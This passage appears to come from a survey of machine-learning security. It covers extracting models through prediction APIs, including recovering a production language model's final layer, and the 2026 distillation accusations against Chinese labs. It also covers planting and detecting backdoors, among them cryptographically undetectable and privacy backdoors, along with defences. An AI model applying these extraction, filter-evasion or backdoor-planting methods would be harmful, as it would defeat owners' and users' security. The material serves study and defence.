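The attacker knows x and reads p from the answer, so each query gives one linear equation in d + 1 unknowns. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues pointed out in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) that d + 1 queries therefore reveal the whole model, as long as no equation follows from the others. With two input features, any three points that don't lie on one line are enough.

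| Query (x₁, x₂) | Probability returned | ln(p / (1 − p)) | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 62.25% | 0.5 | b = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 92.41% | 2.5 | w₁ + b = 2.5 |
| (0, 1) | 37.75% | −0.5 | w₂ + b = −0.5 |

The attacker subtracts b and gets w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1. The copy can now answer any query without the original. For the input (3, 4), it computes 6 − 4 + 0.5 = 2.5, which gives a probability of 92.41%.

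Tramèr and colleagues copied logistic regressions trained on several public datasets with 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which would have cost less than $0.10 at Google's prices. The number of queries needed depends on the number of input features, not on the size of the training set.

Small neural networks also yield equations, but these are nonlinear, so the attacker has to solve them approximately by gradient descent. For a network with 2,225 parameters, 11,125 queries produced a copy that agreed with the target on 99.96% of test inputs.

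### Training a surrogate on the answers

For a large network, an attacker usually trains a surrogate instead of trying to find the weights. The attacker collects unlabelled inputs, submits them to the target and uses the answers as training labels. The attacker doesn't always need to know the target's architecture, though *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites evidence that knowing it raises fidelity.

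Jagielski and colleagues reduced the number of queries by also training the copy on images the target had not labelled. On CIFAR-10, 250 queries gave a copy with 87.98% accuracy and 4,000 gave one with 93.29%, compared with 95.75% for the target. Their attacker had all 50,000 of the target's training images, but not the labels. An outsider seldom has those images.

They also attacked an image classifier trained on a billion Instagram pictures. They trained a network on about 130,000 public photographs, using the classifier's answers as labels, and its top five guesses included the correct label 84.8% of the time. The same network trained with the photographs' ordinary labels was right 83.5% of the time by the same measure. Copying therefore helped only slightly where good labels were already free, and would be more useful where labelling requires an expert.

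Learned copies don't reliably reproduce the target's mistakes. Jagielski and colleagues gave an attacker a clothing classifier's training images and settings, but the resulting copies agreed with the classifier on only 93.4% of test images and 67.1% of adversarial examples. Giving the copies the same random starting weights and order of examples as the target raised agreement on the test images only to 93.7%, so those two factors explain little of the gap. Copies of a house-number classifier in the same paper reached 97.6%, so 93.4% isn't a general limit.

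### Recovering a small network algebraically

Jagielski and colleagues also found a way to compute the weights without training a copy. Their method works on networks with one hidden layer whose units replace negative values with zero. As the attacker moves the input along a straight line, the output changes at a constant rate until a unit switches on or off, when the rate changes abruptly.

Suppose a unit computes 2x₁ − x₂ − 1 and the network multiplies its result by 3. When the unit switches on, the output's slope changes by 6 in the x₁ direction and by −3 in the x₂ direction. The ratio of these changes, 2 to −1, gives the unit's input weights up to a common factor that doesn't affect the function. The attacker uses further queries to find which side of the kink is "on". After doing this for every unit, the attacker can find the last layer by solving a set of linear equations.

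The attack took about 12 queries per parameter. On a digit classifier with 100,000 parameters, the copy disagreed with the target on 2 of 10,000 test digits. But the attacker needs the network's raw scores at full 64-bit precision. Deeper networks are also harder to copy, because it is hard to tell which layer caused a kink in the output, and small errors in copying one layer grow in the next.

### What the hardness results leave open

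Some networks are provably hard to copy. Jagielski and colleagues constructed networks with 3k hidden units that give a distinctive answer on only one in pᵏ inputs, where p is the number of values each input feature can take. For pixels with 256 values and k = 4 (12 hidden units), an attacker might need about 4.3 billion queries to find it. They also proved that checking whether two networks are equivalent is NP-hard even when both sets of weights are known, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. Das and colleagues had earlier shown that, to copy a deep network with random weights faithfully, gradient descent and similar methods need a number of examples that grows exponentially with depth.

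These proofs concern worst cases, random networks or particular ways of learning. In the first example, a copy that missed the hidden answer would still be right on all but one in 4.3 billion inputs, which would be accurate enough for most attackers. The third result doesn't apply to the kink method because that method compares individual answers precisely, while gradient descent learns from averages. An attacker may also have access to more than the model's answers. Batina and colleagues recovered a network's weights by measuring the power that a chip used while running it.

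### One layer of a production language model

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used algebra to extract part of commercial language models. A language model's last layer multiplies h internal numbers by a matrix to produce a score for every token in its vocabulary. If h were 2 and the vocabulary had three tokens, every set of three scores would lie on the same plane, whatever the prompt. With a real model, an attacker can find h by collecting many sets of scores and counting the independent directions among them. Those directions also give the matrix, apart from an unknown change of coordinates.

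Commercial services returned only a few of the highest scores, but they let customers raise the scores of chosen tokens, so an attacker could raise one token after another until the service returned its score. Carlini and colleagues spent less than $20 to recover the whole final matrices of OpenAI's ada and babbage models (h = 1,024 and 2,048). They also found h for gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that recovering its matrix would cost less than $2,000 in queries. OpenAI and Google changed their services after the researchers reported the attack.

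The matrix can't generate text without the layers before it, so nobody copied a working chatbot this way. But the attack revealed design details that the companies had kept secret.

### Using a copy to attack the original

An attacker with only black-box access to a model can use white-box methods to make adversarial examples on a copy, then try them on the original. In Jagielski and colleagues' tests of algebraically recovered networks, every adversarial example made on the copy also fooled the original. Learned copies are less exact, but they have helped evade commercial products.

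In 2019, security researchers Will Pearce and Nick Landers copied the model in Proofpoint's email filter. The filter wrote its scores into message headers, where recipients could read them. Pearce and Landers collected these scores, trained a surrogate model on them and used it to find words that improved an email's score. Emails written with those words then received better scores from the real filter. The flaw's entry in the public vulnerability database, CVE-2019-20634, describes the method but gives no success rate.

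Maria Rigaki and Sebastian Garcia tested model extraction on malware detectors and antivirus products in *Stealing and Evading Malware Classifiers and Antivirus at Low False Positive Conditions* (2022). Their best surrogates agreed with antivirus products on up to 99% of files after fewer than 4,000 queries. Malware altered to fool the surrogates also evaded the products, though less often than malware altered by querying the products directly. A surrogate is still useful because querying a product directly is slow and can alert its maker if the product is connected to the internet.

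Copies can also help with privacy attacks. Tramèr and colleagues used 41,216 queries to copy a face classifier covering 40 people, then ran model inversion on the copy. Recovering one face by querying the original directly would have taken about 20,600 queries, so copying saved queries only if the attacker wanted more than two faces. For all 40 faces, copying took about one-twentieth as many queries as attacking the original directly.

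### The distillation disputes of 2026

Training one model on another's answers is also called distillation, and developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. In 2026, American developers accused Chinese competitors of distilling their models without permission. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic says Chinese AI firms, including DeepSeek, 'distilled' Claude* (2026), OpenAI complained to a congressional committee in February that DeepSeek and others were using disguised distillation to "free-ride" on its investment.

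The most detailed accusations come from Anthropic. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, the company accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) followed in September. The table combines the February figures with the September figures, as reported in Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) and unwire.hk's *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (2026).

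| Company | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no figure |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not named | over 3.4 million, June to July |
| Xiaomi | not named | over 400,000, March to April |
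| SenseTime | not named | no figure |

Anthropic had already accused Alibaba in June of 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June (Music Business Worldwide, *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*, 2026). That period overlaps with the one in the September accusation, so the two figures can't be added.

Alibaba's operators allegedly got Claude to write out its reasoning by putting a fixed instruction in every request, then trained the Qwen models on the results. Anthropic says Moonshot instead forwarded nearly 300,000 requests from its own customers to Claude in ten days and presented the replies to them as coming from its Kimi model. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) adds that some of the conversations Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly forwarded contained sensitive information.

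Outsiders can't check these counts, because Anthropic holds the traffic records. It says it identified the companies through internet addresses and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It says unnamed industry partners had seen some of the same activity. Anthropic also competes with these companies and cites the campaigns to support export controls on advanced chips. Even an accurate count of exchanges wouldn't show how much the accused companies' models improved.

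Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made similar accusations in September against five of the same companies and a sixth, StepFun, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). Their accusations add little evidence if the agencies relied on the developers' records, and some of their dates are inconsistent. The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 first appeared.

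China's foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, called the American accusations groundless, according to unwire.hk. Alibaba had not replied to the state-run *Global Times* when the newspaper published Chen and Zhang (2026), *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. In the article, Tian Feng, formerly of SenseTime's research institute, described distillation as common practice and the accusations as an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic agrees that distillation is common and legitimate, so the dispute is about permission and the alleged false accounts.

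### Attack, breach of contract or competition?

A customer who copies a model through its answers sends ordinary requests and receives what the service is meant to provide. Companies have long studied competitors' products, and learning from purchased answers is hard to distinguish from this unless the customer has agreed not to do it. Anthropic and its competitors say their terms forbid copying a model without permission, so a customer who does so may be breaching the contract. The contract doesn't bind anyone who hasn't accepted it, which may include buyers who get the answers from someone else. Anthropic says SenseTime, for example, bought records of conversations with Claude from a third-party supplier.

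The case that someone acted wrongly is stronger if they used false identities or tried to get around a ban. US trade-secret law, for example, allows reverse engineering but treats misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain a secret. Forwarding customers' conversations to another company without telling them would wrong those customers, whatever Anthropic's terms say.

Anthropic can't easily object to others learning from Claude's answers, because it defends training Claude on other people's work without permission. Music publishers are suing it for training on song lyrics without a licence, which it defends as fair use. The disputes differ in that the publishers claim copyright in specific works, while Anthropic's complaint concerns its terms of service and fraudulent access.

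All of this is model extraction in security terms, because the method and the defences are the same whether or not the customer has a right to copy the model.

### Making copying harder

Limits on queries per account make copying harder, but an attacker can open more accounts. The February campaigns averaged roughly 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could also reach. Anthropic says one proxy network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced those the company banned.

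Less precise answers stop the algebraic attack on neural networks, but simpler models can still be copied. In the two-input example, rounding to the nearest 10% would return 60%, 90% and 40%. The attacker would then calculate w₁ ≈ 1.79, w₂ ≈ −0.81 and b ≈ 0.41, and the copy would give 92.7% for the input (3, 4), where the original gives 92.4%. When models returned only labels, Tramèr and colleagues needed up to 100 times as many queries but still matched some models on over 99% of inputs. Returning only labels also deprives honest customers of the confidence scores. Hiding all but the top five scores did not weaken the copy of the Instagram classifier.

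Providers monitor for patterns across queries. A single request for careful data analysis is unremarkable, but Anthropic describes receiving variations of one such prompt tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Requests forwarded from real customers would be harder to detect because they resemble normal use. The NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers. A wrongly suspected customer would then get worse answers without knowing why.

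Watermarks help an owner identify a copy after the theft. The owner trains the model to give unusual answers to a few secret inputs, or biases its choice of words in a way that only a statistical test can detect. The owner then looks for the same signs in the suspected copy. The copy may not show them if the thief's queries never include the secret inputs or if the thief rewrites the answers before training.

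Differential privacy doesn't prevent copying, because it limits how much a model depends on any one training record but doesn't hide the function the trained model computes. If the owner of the two-input model had added noise during training, w₁ might have come out as 2.3 instead of 2, and three queries would still have revealed it. The copy would keep the original's privacy guarantee for the people in the training data, since that guarantee covers anything an attacker computes from the model's answers.

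## How backdoors differ from the other threats, tested on borderline cases

Suppose a car's software reads a stop sign with a yellow sticker on it as an 80 km/h speed limit. Gao and colleagues use a case like this to illustrate backdoors, but an adversarial patch, targeted poisoning or a plain error could cause the same misreading. An investigator who has the sign, the sticker and the model can narrow down the cause by changing one thing at a time. The table shows how the model would probably read the sign in each test.

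| Cause | Without the sticker | With other stickers | Other signs with the yellow sticker | Separately trained model | After retraining on trusted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial patch | Correct | Mostly correct | Wrong if the patch is universal, otherwise mostly correct | Sometimes wrong | Often correct, until the attacker computes a new patch |
| Backdoor | Correct | Mostly correct | Wrong, usually with the same answer each time | Correct | Correct |
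| Targeted poisoning | Depends on which view of the sign the attacker chose | Depends on the view | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Plain error | Correct only if the sticker was hiding something important | Similar errors | Scattered errors | May also be wrong | Often still wrong |

The other stickers should match the yellow one in size and position. If they cause the same error, the sticker probably just covers part of the word. If a plain yellow square fools the model far more often than plain squares of other colours, that suggests a backdoor or something odd in the training data, because adversarial patches usually have an intricate, computed pattern.

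One misreading proves little, so the investigator should repeat each test on many signs. If a sound model misreads 5% of signs with stickers, and the errors are independent, it has about a 7.5% chance of misreading three or more out of twenty and practically no chance of misreading eighteen.

The separately trained model must not share data or pretrained weights with the car's model, or it may contain the same backdoor. A correct reading from this model doesn't rule out a patch, since patches often fail to transfer to other models. Retraining has to start from new random weights, because fine-tuning can leave a backdoor in place. The investigator should then compute a new patch for the retrained model. If the new patch works as well as the old one, retraining has only changed which patterns fool the model.

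These tests can miss a combined attack. Abbasi and colleagues describe AdvTrojan, which works only when a poisoned model receives a specially computed perturbation. If the investigator tried a plain sticker on the poisoned model, or the perturbation on a clean one, neither would have any effect. The investigator would probably conclude that the sticker was an ordinary patch that transfers badly, and would overlook the tampering.

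### Five claims about backdoors

Researchers usually distinguish backdoors from other attacks by some or all of these claims:

- An attacker can plant a backdoor at almost any stage of a model's life.
- The attacker chooses the trigger, whereas the model determines which perturbation will work.
- One trigger works on any input.
- A backdoored model keeps its clean accuracy.
- Only backdoor attacks require control of both training data and testing data.

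The last claim comes from Vassilev and colleagues, and the other four come from Gao and colleagues. All five describe the typical backdoor well, but each has exceptions.

### When the attacker acts

The claim about stages is the best supported, since researchers have planted backdoors through data, code, weights and a running computer's memory. But the stage at which an attacker acted doesn't always identify the type of attack, because anyone who plants a backdoor through training data is also poisoning that data.

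Some attacks happen in two stages. Abbasi and colleagues cite a 2023 method by Dong and colleagues that prepares a model so that flipping a single bit after deployment activates the backdoor. An inspector who tested the model before release would find no working backdoor, even though the attacker had only one bit left to flip.

The survey also lists "inference-time" backdoors, including universal image perturbations that make models for images and text behave as the attacker wants. Some of these methods require no access to training. If nobody has changed the model, such a perturbation is a universal adversarial perturbation, even though the survey calls it a backdoor.

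### Who chooses the pattern

A backdoor attacker has the practical advantage of choosing the trigger freely. The trigger can be an object that a camera sees clearly from any angle, such as a pair of sunglasses, rather than whatever pattern the optimisation produces.

Some backdoor attackers, however, use many triggers instead of one fixed pattern. In *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Salem, Wen and colleagues (2020) trained image classifiers to respond to triggers that vary in pattern and position. In their simplest method, the attacker fills a small patch with random values and puts it at a random place from a chosen set, and the model learns to give the attacker's answer to any such patch. On CIFAR-10 this worked almost every time, and the backdoored model's accuracy on clean images was 92%, compared with 92.4% for a model without a backdoor. If the car had a backdoor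 like this, many other stickers would also cause the error, and the investigator might blame the hidden letters. A separately trained model would still read the sign correctly, which would reveal the difference.

In another method, the attacker trains the classifier together with a second network that generates the triggers. The best trigger then depends on the model, as an adversarial perturbation does. But a backdoor attacker can also adjust the model to suit the trigger, whereas someone making an adversarial example cannot change the model.

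### One pattern for every input

Like a backdoor trigger, a universal patch works on many inputs, but an attacker can compute one without tampering with the model. Gao and colleagues call it a "ghost" backdoor for this reason. They say triggers usually succeed more often, especially when the attacker wants a particular wrong answer.

Backdoors and adversarial examples have overlapping success rates, so an investigator who measured an 80% success rate could not tell from that alone which attack it was. Earrings used as a backdoor trigger for face recognition could succeed less often than the adversarial stickers that Eykholt and colleagues computed for an untampered sign classifier, although the tasks were different.

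Conversely, some backdoors need a new trigger for each input. Abbasi and colleagues describe one in which a generator computes a separate trigger for every image, so an attacker can't reuse a trigger on another image. If the sticker were such a trigger, moving it to another sign would have no effect, and the backdoor would look like an ordinary adversarial example.

### Accuracy on ordinary inputs

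Like a backdoor, targeted poisoning can leave clean accuracy almost unchanged, and an adversarial example doesn't change the model at all. Normal clean accuracy is therefore evidence against availability poisoning but not against any of the other threats.

A fall in accuracy doesn't rule out a backdoor either. The earring trigger sharply lowered accuracy in one network, though a competent attacker would try to avoid such a loss.

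Timing distinguishes targeted poisoning from a backdoor more clearly, because only the poisoner has to choose the victim before training.

### Control of training and testing data

Vassilev and colleagues describe ways to plant a backdoor by changing the source code or the model's parameters, without touching the training data. *Privacy Backdoors* (Feng and Tramèr, 2024) cites work by Hong and colleagues, who planted backdoors by editing a pretrained model's weights by hand.

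The attacker doesn't always need to control the testing data either. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) explains that a trigger can be a feature an input already has, such as a rare car colour or a certain combination of words. If someone trained a driving system to overlook cars of that colour, any owner of such a car could set off the backdoor without knowing it existed. The attacker couldn't control when this happened, which would suit someone who wanted to cause accidents but not someone who wanted to enter a particular building.

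A backdoor attacker needs a way to influence the model, and the trigger has to reach the deployed system. Controlling both datasets is the most common way to arrange this.

### Triggers that nobody planted

In all of these examples, somebody changed the model or its training data. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, question whether a defender can detect such a change from the data alone. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet without changing the labels. The trained model then tended to classify pictures of other things as "cat" when they added a hat. A person checking the data would have seen correctly labeled cats in hats.

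The same thing can happen without any tampering. A small tennis ball added to another picture can make an ImageNet model answer "tennis ball". Liu and colleagues found in 2019 that antlers make a CIFAR-10 model more likely to answer "deer". Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that a defender can't distinguish a trigger from a natural feature without making assumptions about the data or the attack. They point out that existing defences all make such assumptions:

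- Poisoned items look different from clean ones inside the network. An attacker who knows about the defence can make them look similar.
- The trigger is small or has a particular shape. A hat may not fit the description.
- Poisoned items don't help the model classify clean ones. Clean-label attacks can get around this.
- The features a model needs appear in more training items than an attacker can poison. Many useful features are rare.

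Their own defence assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. For a feature φ, let g(k) be the average output for examples with that feature, such as the score for the given label, when the training set contains exactly k other examples with it. The strength of the feature is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k).

Suppose one more picture of a rare dog breed raises the average score on other pictures of that breed from 40 to 45, while one more picture with some sky in it raises the score on pictures with sky by 0.01. The breed is a much stronger feature, with a strength of 5 compared with 0.01. To measure a trigger's strength, Khaddaj and colleagues put a red square on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data. Their defence uses an approximation that needs less computation to find the images that contain the strongest feature,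 then removes them. They report that it works against a variety of standard attacks.

They argue that a natural feature stronger than the planted trigger would make a better trigger, so there is no reason for a defence to flag the planted one first. That makes sense if the only concern is how easily an attacker can manipulate the model. But a developer who removed every picture of a rare dog breed would lose useful training data, while one who removed the planted red squares would lose almost nothing.

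The tennis ball is also a weak example. A picture with a tennis ball pasted into it does contain a tennis ball, so the label "tennis ball" is wrong only if the original subject is the one correct answer. The hats are more convincing, since a hat on a dog is no good reason to answer "cat".

The argument applies to a defender who has only the data. A developer who also knows each picture's source may notice that all the cats in hats came from one new account. If a backdoor is behaviour that somebody planted, the tennis ball isn't one, though an attacker can exploit it the same way. The distinction affects the remedy. If many speed limit signs in the training pictures had a yellow panel below them, a cleanly trained model could learn to associate yellow squares with speed limits. The sticker tests would point to a backdoor, but retraining on similar pictures from a trusted source would not remove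 the error.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Inspecting the finished model has limits too. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that hires a dishonest company to train a loan classifier. The company keeps a secret key k. It can use k to turn any application x into a slightly different one, A(x, k), that gets the opposite answer:

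F(A(x, k)) = −F(x),

where the two possible answers are +1 and −1. The company could then sell applicants advice on which details to change. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can distinguish the bank's model from an honestly trained one.

One of their constructions uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone can check the signature with a public key. The company adds a signature checker to the classifier. The checker treats one part of each application as a message and another part as its signature, and it overrides the classifier's answer if the signature is valid. An honest application has practically no chance of containing a valid signature.

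This backdoor works with any classifier and requires no training data. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which is a standard assumption in cryptography. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Even someone who sees several altered applications can't use them to alter a new one. But the proof of undetectability covers only testers who send queries, and someone who examines the model's weights might notice the signature checker.

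Another construction stays hidden even from someone who has the weights and the training data. It applies to a type of network with one hidden layer, in which the first-layer weights are random and fixed and only the last layer is trained. The company follows the training procedure exactly, on the data the bank specified, and tampers only with the random numbers. Detecting the tampering would require solving certain lattice problems that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. To use the backdoor, the attacker adds the key to the input, so anyone who obtains an application before and after the change can recover the key by subtraction.

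Goldwasser and colleagues list four differences between these backdoors and naturally occurring adversarial examples:

- The company can plant the backdoor even if honest training would produce a model with no adversarial examples.
- Only someone with the key can use it.
- It can survive a check that the company followed the training procedure, because the random numbers may be the only thing it changed.
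- The change to the input is much smaller, at about d^ε for a small ε, compared with about √d, where d is the number of input values.

The difference in size may not hold in practice. The √d figure comes from geometry and applies to any classifier that doesn't put nearly every input in the same class, but ordinary trained networks often fail after much smaller changes.

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, extended the idea to pretrained deep image classifiers. They add random noise to some of the weights in the final layers and give that noise slightly more variation along one secret direction, which involves only a few of the weights. Finding that direction is a version of the sparse PCA problem. If the direction involves 22 of 512 weights, there are about 2 × 10³⁸ possible sets to check. Nobody has proved that a cleverer search is impossible,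 so the guarantee of undetectability depends on a widely believed conjecture.

On CIFAR-10, the backdoor worked on 93.5% to 99.6% of triggered images, depending on the network. The researchers tried three existing detectors on nine combinations of network and dataset. The detectors' average advantage over guessing was 0.12. Fine-tuning weakened the backdoor only in some cases.

The proof compares the backdoored model with a copy of the original with ordinary noise added. It doesn't cover a defender who can compare the model's weights with the original weights. The attack also lowered clean accuracy by roughly 1.5 to 8 percentage points, which a buyer who knew the original's accuracy might notice.

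Both papers recommend looking for ways to disable a backdoor without finding it first. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest a form of randomised smoothing, which works if the attacker's change is small compared with the noise. However, an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can plan for a larger change. They also prove that an attacker can build a network that gradient descent doesn't alter. Fine-tuning would then leave the backdoor intact, though a customer might notice that it had no effect on anything else either.

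These results concern finding a backdoor without knowing its trigger, so they are less discouraging for the investigator who already has the yellow sticker and can try it on other signs and other models.

### Poisoning a model to learn its secrets

Most privacy attacks leave the model unchanged, but in *Truth Serum*, Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022) poisoned training data so that the trained model would reveal more about other people's records.

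Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a photograph of a ship was in the training data. The attacker adds several copies of the photograph, all with the same wrong label, such as "frog". If the correctly labelled original is also there, its label contradicts theirs, so it has an unusually large effect on the model. Adding correctly labelled copies would reduce the original's effect, because the model would then recognise the ship whether or not the original was present.

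In one CIFAR-10 example, the model's confidence that a photograph showed a ship was between 99.98% and 100% when the photograph was not in the training data and between 99.99% and 100% when it was, so an attacker could hardly distinguish the two cases. After the researchers added 16 mislabelled copies of the photograph to the training data, the ranges were 0% to 2.4% without the original and 0.4% to 28.5% with it. Any confidence above 2.4% then indicated that the original was in the training data.

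Across 250 target images, adding eight copies of each raised the attack's true positive rate from 7% to 59% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The images that had been hardest to identify lost the most protection. For the hardest 5%, four copies raised the true positive rate from 0.1% to 43%. The attack was easy to run, since a single confidence threshold for all images worked nearly as well as training 128 shadow models.

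The attacker has to know the photograph, or a very similar one, before the model is trained. Poisoning for all 250 targets at once lowered accuracy from 92% to 88%. A developer could find the copies by checking for duplicates with conflicting labels. Differential privacy would limit the attack, since its guarantee also holds for a poisoned dataset.

An attack that poisons training data to extract private information is both data poisoning and privacy extraction. The two categories can overlap because poisoning is a method and privacy extraction is a goal. The attack isn't a backdoor, because no trigger makes the model behave differently on other inputs.

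### Pretrained models that trap data

Feng and Tramèr came closer to a true backdoor by altering a pretrained model so that it stores some of the data a victim later fine-tunes it on. The attacker sets up a unit that computes w·x + b and activates on very few inputs. When a training record x activates the unit, gradient descent changes its weights in proportion to x. The attacker makes this update large enough to switch the unit off, so later records can't overwrite the stored one.

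An attacker who knows the unit's original weights and later obtains the new ones can recover x by dividing the change in each weight by the change in b, much as a server can recover a picture from gradients in federated learning. With many such units, the attacker can collect many records. The unit switches off properly only if the model misclassifies the trapped record, which happens with probability about 1 − 1/C when there are C classes.

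Feng and Tramèr recovered recognisable grey images from a vision model and nearly perfect sentences from a language model. They reported only fine-tuning runs in which the model remained useful, because traps that fail to close can ruin it. The altered models were also less accurate than clean ones. Recovering data from these large models required access to the fine-tuned weights. Without access to the weights, they reconstructed an image from a small network in under 10,000 queries.

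A simpler trap responds only to one chosen record and shows with certainty whether the victim trained on it. In tests against DP-SGD, it leaked almost as much as the privacy proof allows. A loose guarantee such as ε = 8 therefore offers little protection if the pretrained weights come from an attacker.

Another paper with the same main title, *Privacy Backdoors* (2024), describes poisoned pretrained image and language models that make membership inference more precise. As a short-term defence, it recommends that developers publish checksums so that users can detect altered copies of well-known models. Checksums don't protect users if the original publisher is the attacker.

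These traps resemble backdoors because an attacker plants hidden behaviour that a particular input activates. But the victim supplies that input during training, and the model stores a record instead of giving a wrong answer. "Privacy backdoor" is a reasonable name as long as "trigger" can include a record that the attacker has never seen.

### Backdoors as ownership marks

A model's owner can also plant a backdoor in it as a watermark, with secret test inputs as the triggers. *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (2018) proposes this method for neural networks.

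Such a watermark meets both technical conditions for a backdoor. *Have You Stolen My Model?* (2018), which examines ways to evade watermarks, describes this as a good use of backdoors. The definition of a backdoor therefore shouldn't require a malicious purpose. A customer who finds an unexplained trigger can't tell from the model alone whether it is a watermark or an attack. A thief can also try to remove a watermark with the same methods that defenders use against backdoors.

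Gao and colleagues mention that people can also use backdoors to check whether a company has deleted data they contributed. A contributor could put a trigger in their own records, ask the company to delete those records, and test whether the retrained model still responds to the trigger. This is membership inference using a backdoor, done by the contributor to protect their own privacy.

### The threats side by side

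In the table below, "clean retraining" means training again from new random weights with trusted data and code. For a backdoor, the source of random numbers must be trustworthy too.

| Threat | Stage | What the attacker must control | Visible signs | Does clean retraining cure it? | Test that finds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example, including universal patches | Deployment | The input, or part of it | Errors on altered inputs only | No, because the attacker can compute a new perturbation | Attack the model within a stated limit |
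| Availability poisoning | Data collection, updating | Some training data | Lower clean accuracy | Yes | Measure accuracy on trusted examples |
| Targeted poisoning | Data collection, updating | Some training data | Usually none except the chosen error | Yes | Compare the answer with that of a cleanly trained model |
| Backdoor | Any except testing | Data, code, weights or memory, and usually the later input | Usually none until the trigger appears | Yes, unless the attacker can alter the deployed model again | Try a suspected trigger on many inputs and on a separate model; no reliable test without the trigger |
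| Natural trigger | Arises in training; attacker acts at deployment | The input | Errors when the feature appears | Not if the trusted data have the same pattern | Add the feature to other inputs |
| Extraction of training data, including membership inference | Mostly deployment | Queries, or access to weights or updates | Perhaps unusual queries | Only for records left out of the new training set | Run the attack on known members and non-members |
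| Poisoning that increases leakage | Data collection, then deployment | Some training data, and queries | Copies with conflicting labels | It removes only the extra leakage | Search for such copies and measure leakage without them |
| Privacy backdoor | Before fine-tuning, then deployment | Pretrained weights, and later queries or weights | Some loss of accuracy | Yes, for the new model | Compare the pretrained weights with a trusted original |
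| Model extraction | Deployment | Queries | Perhaps unusual queries | No | Monitor queries, or look for an ownership mark in a suspected copy |
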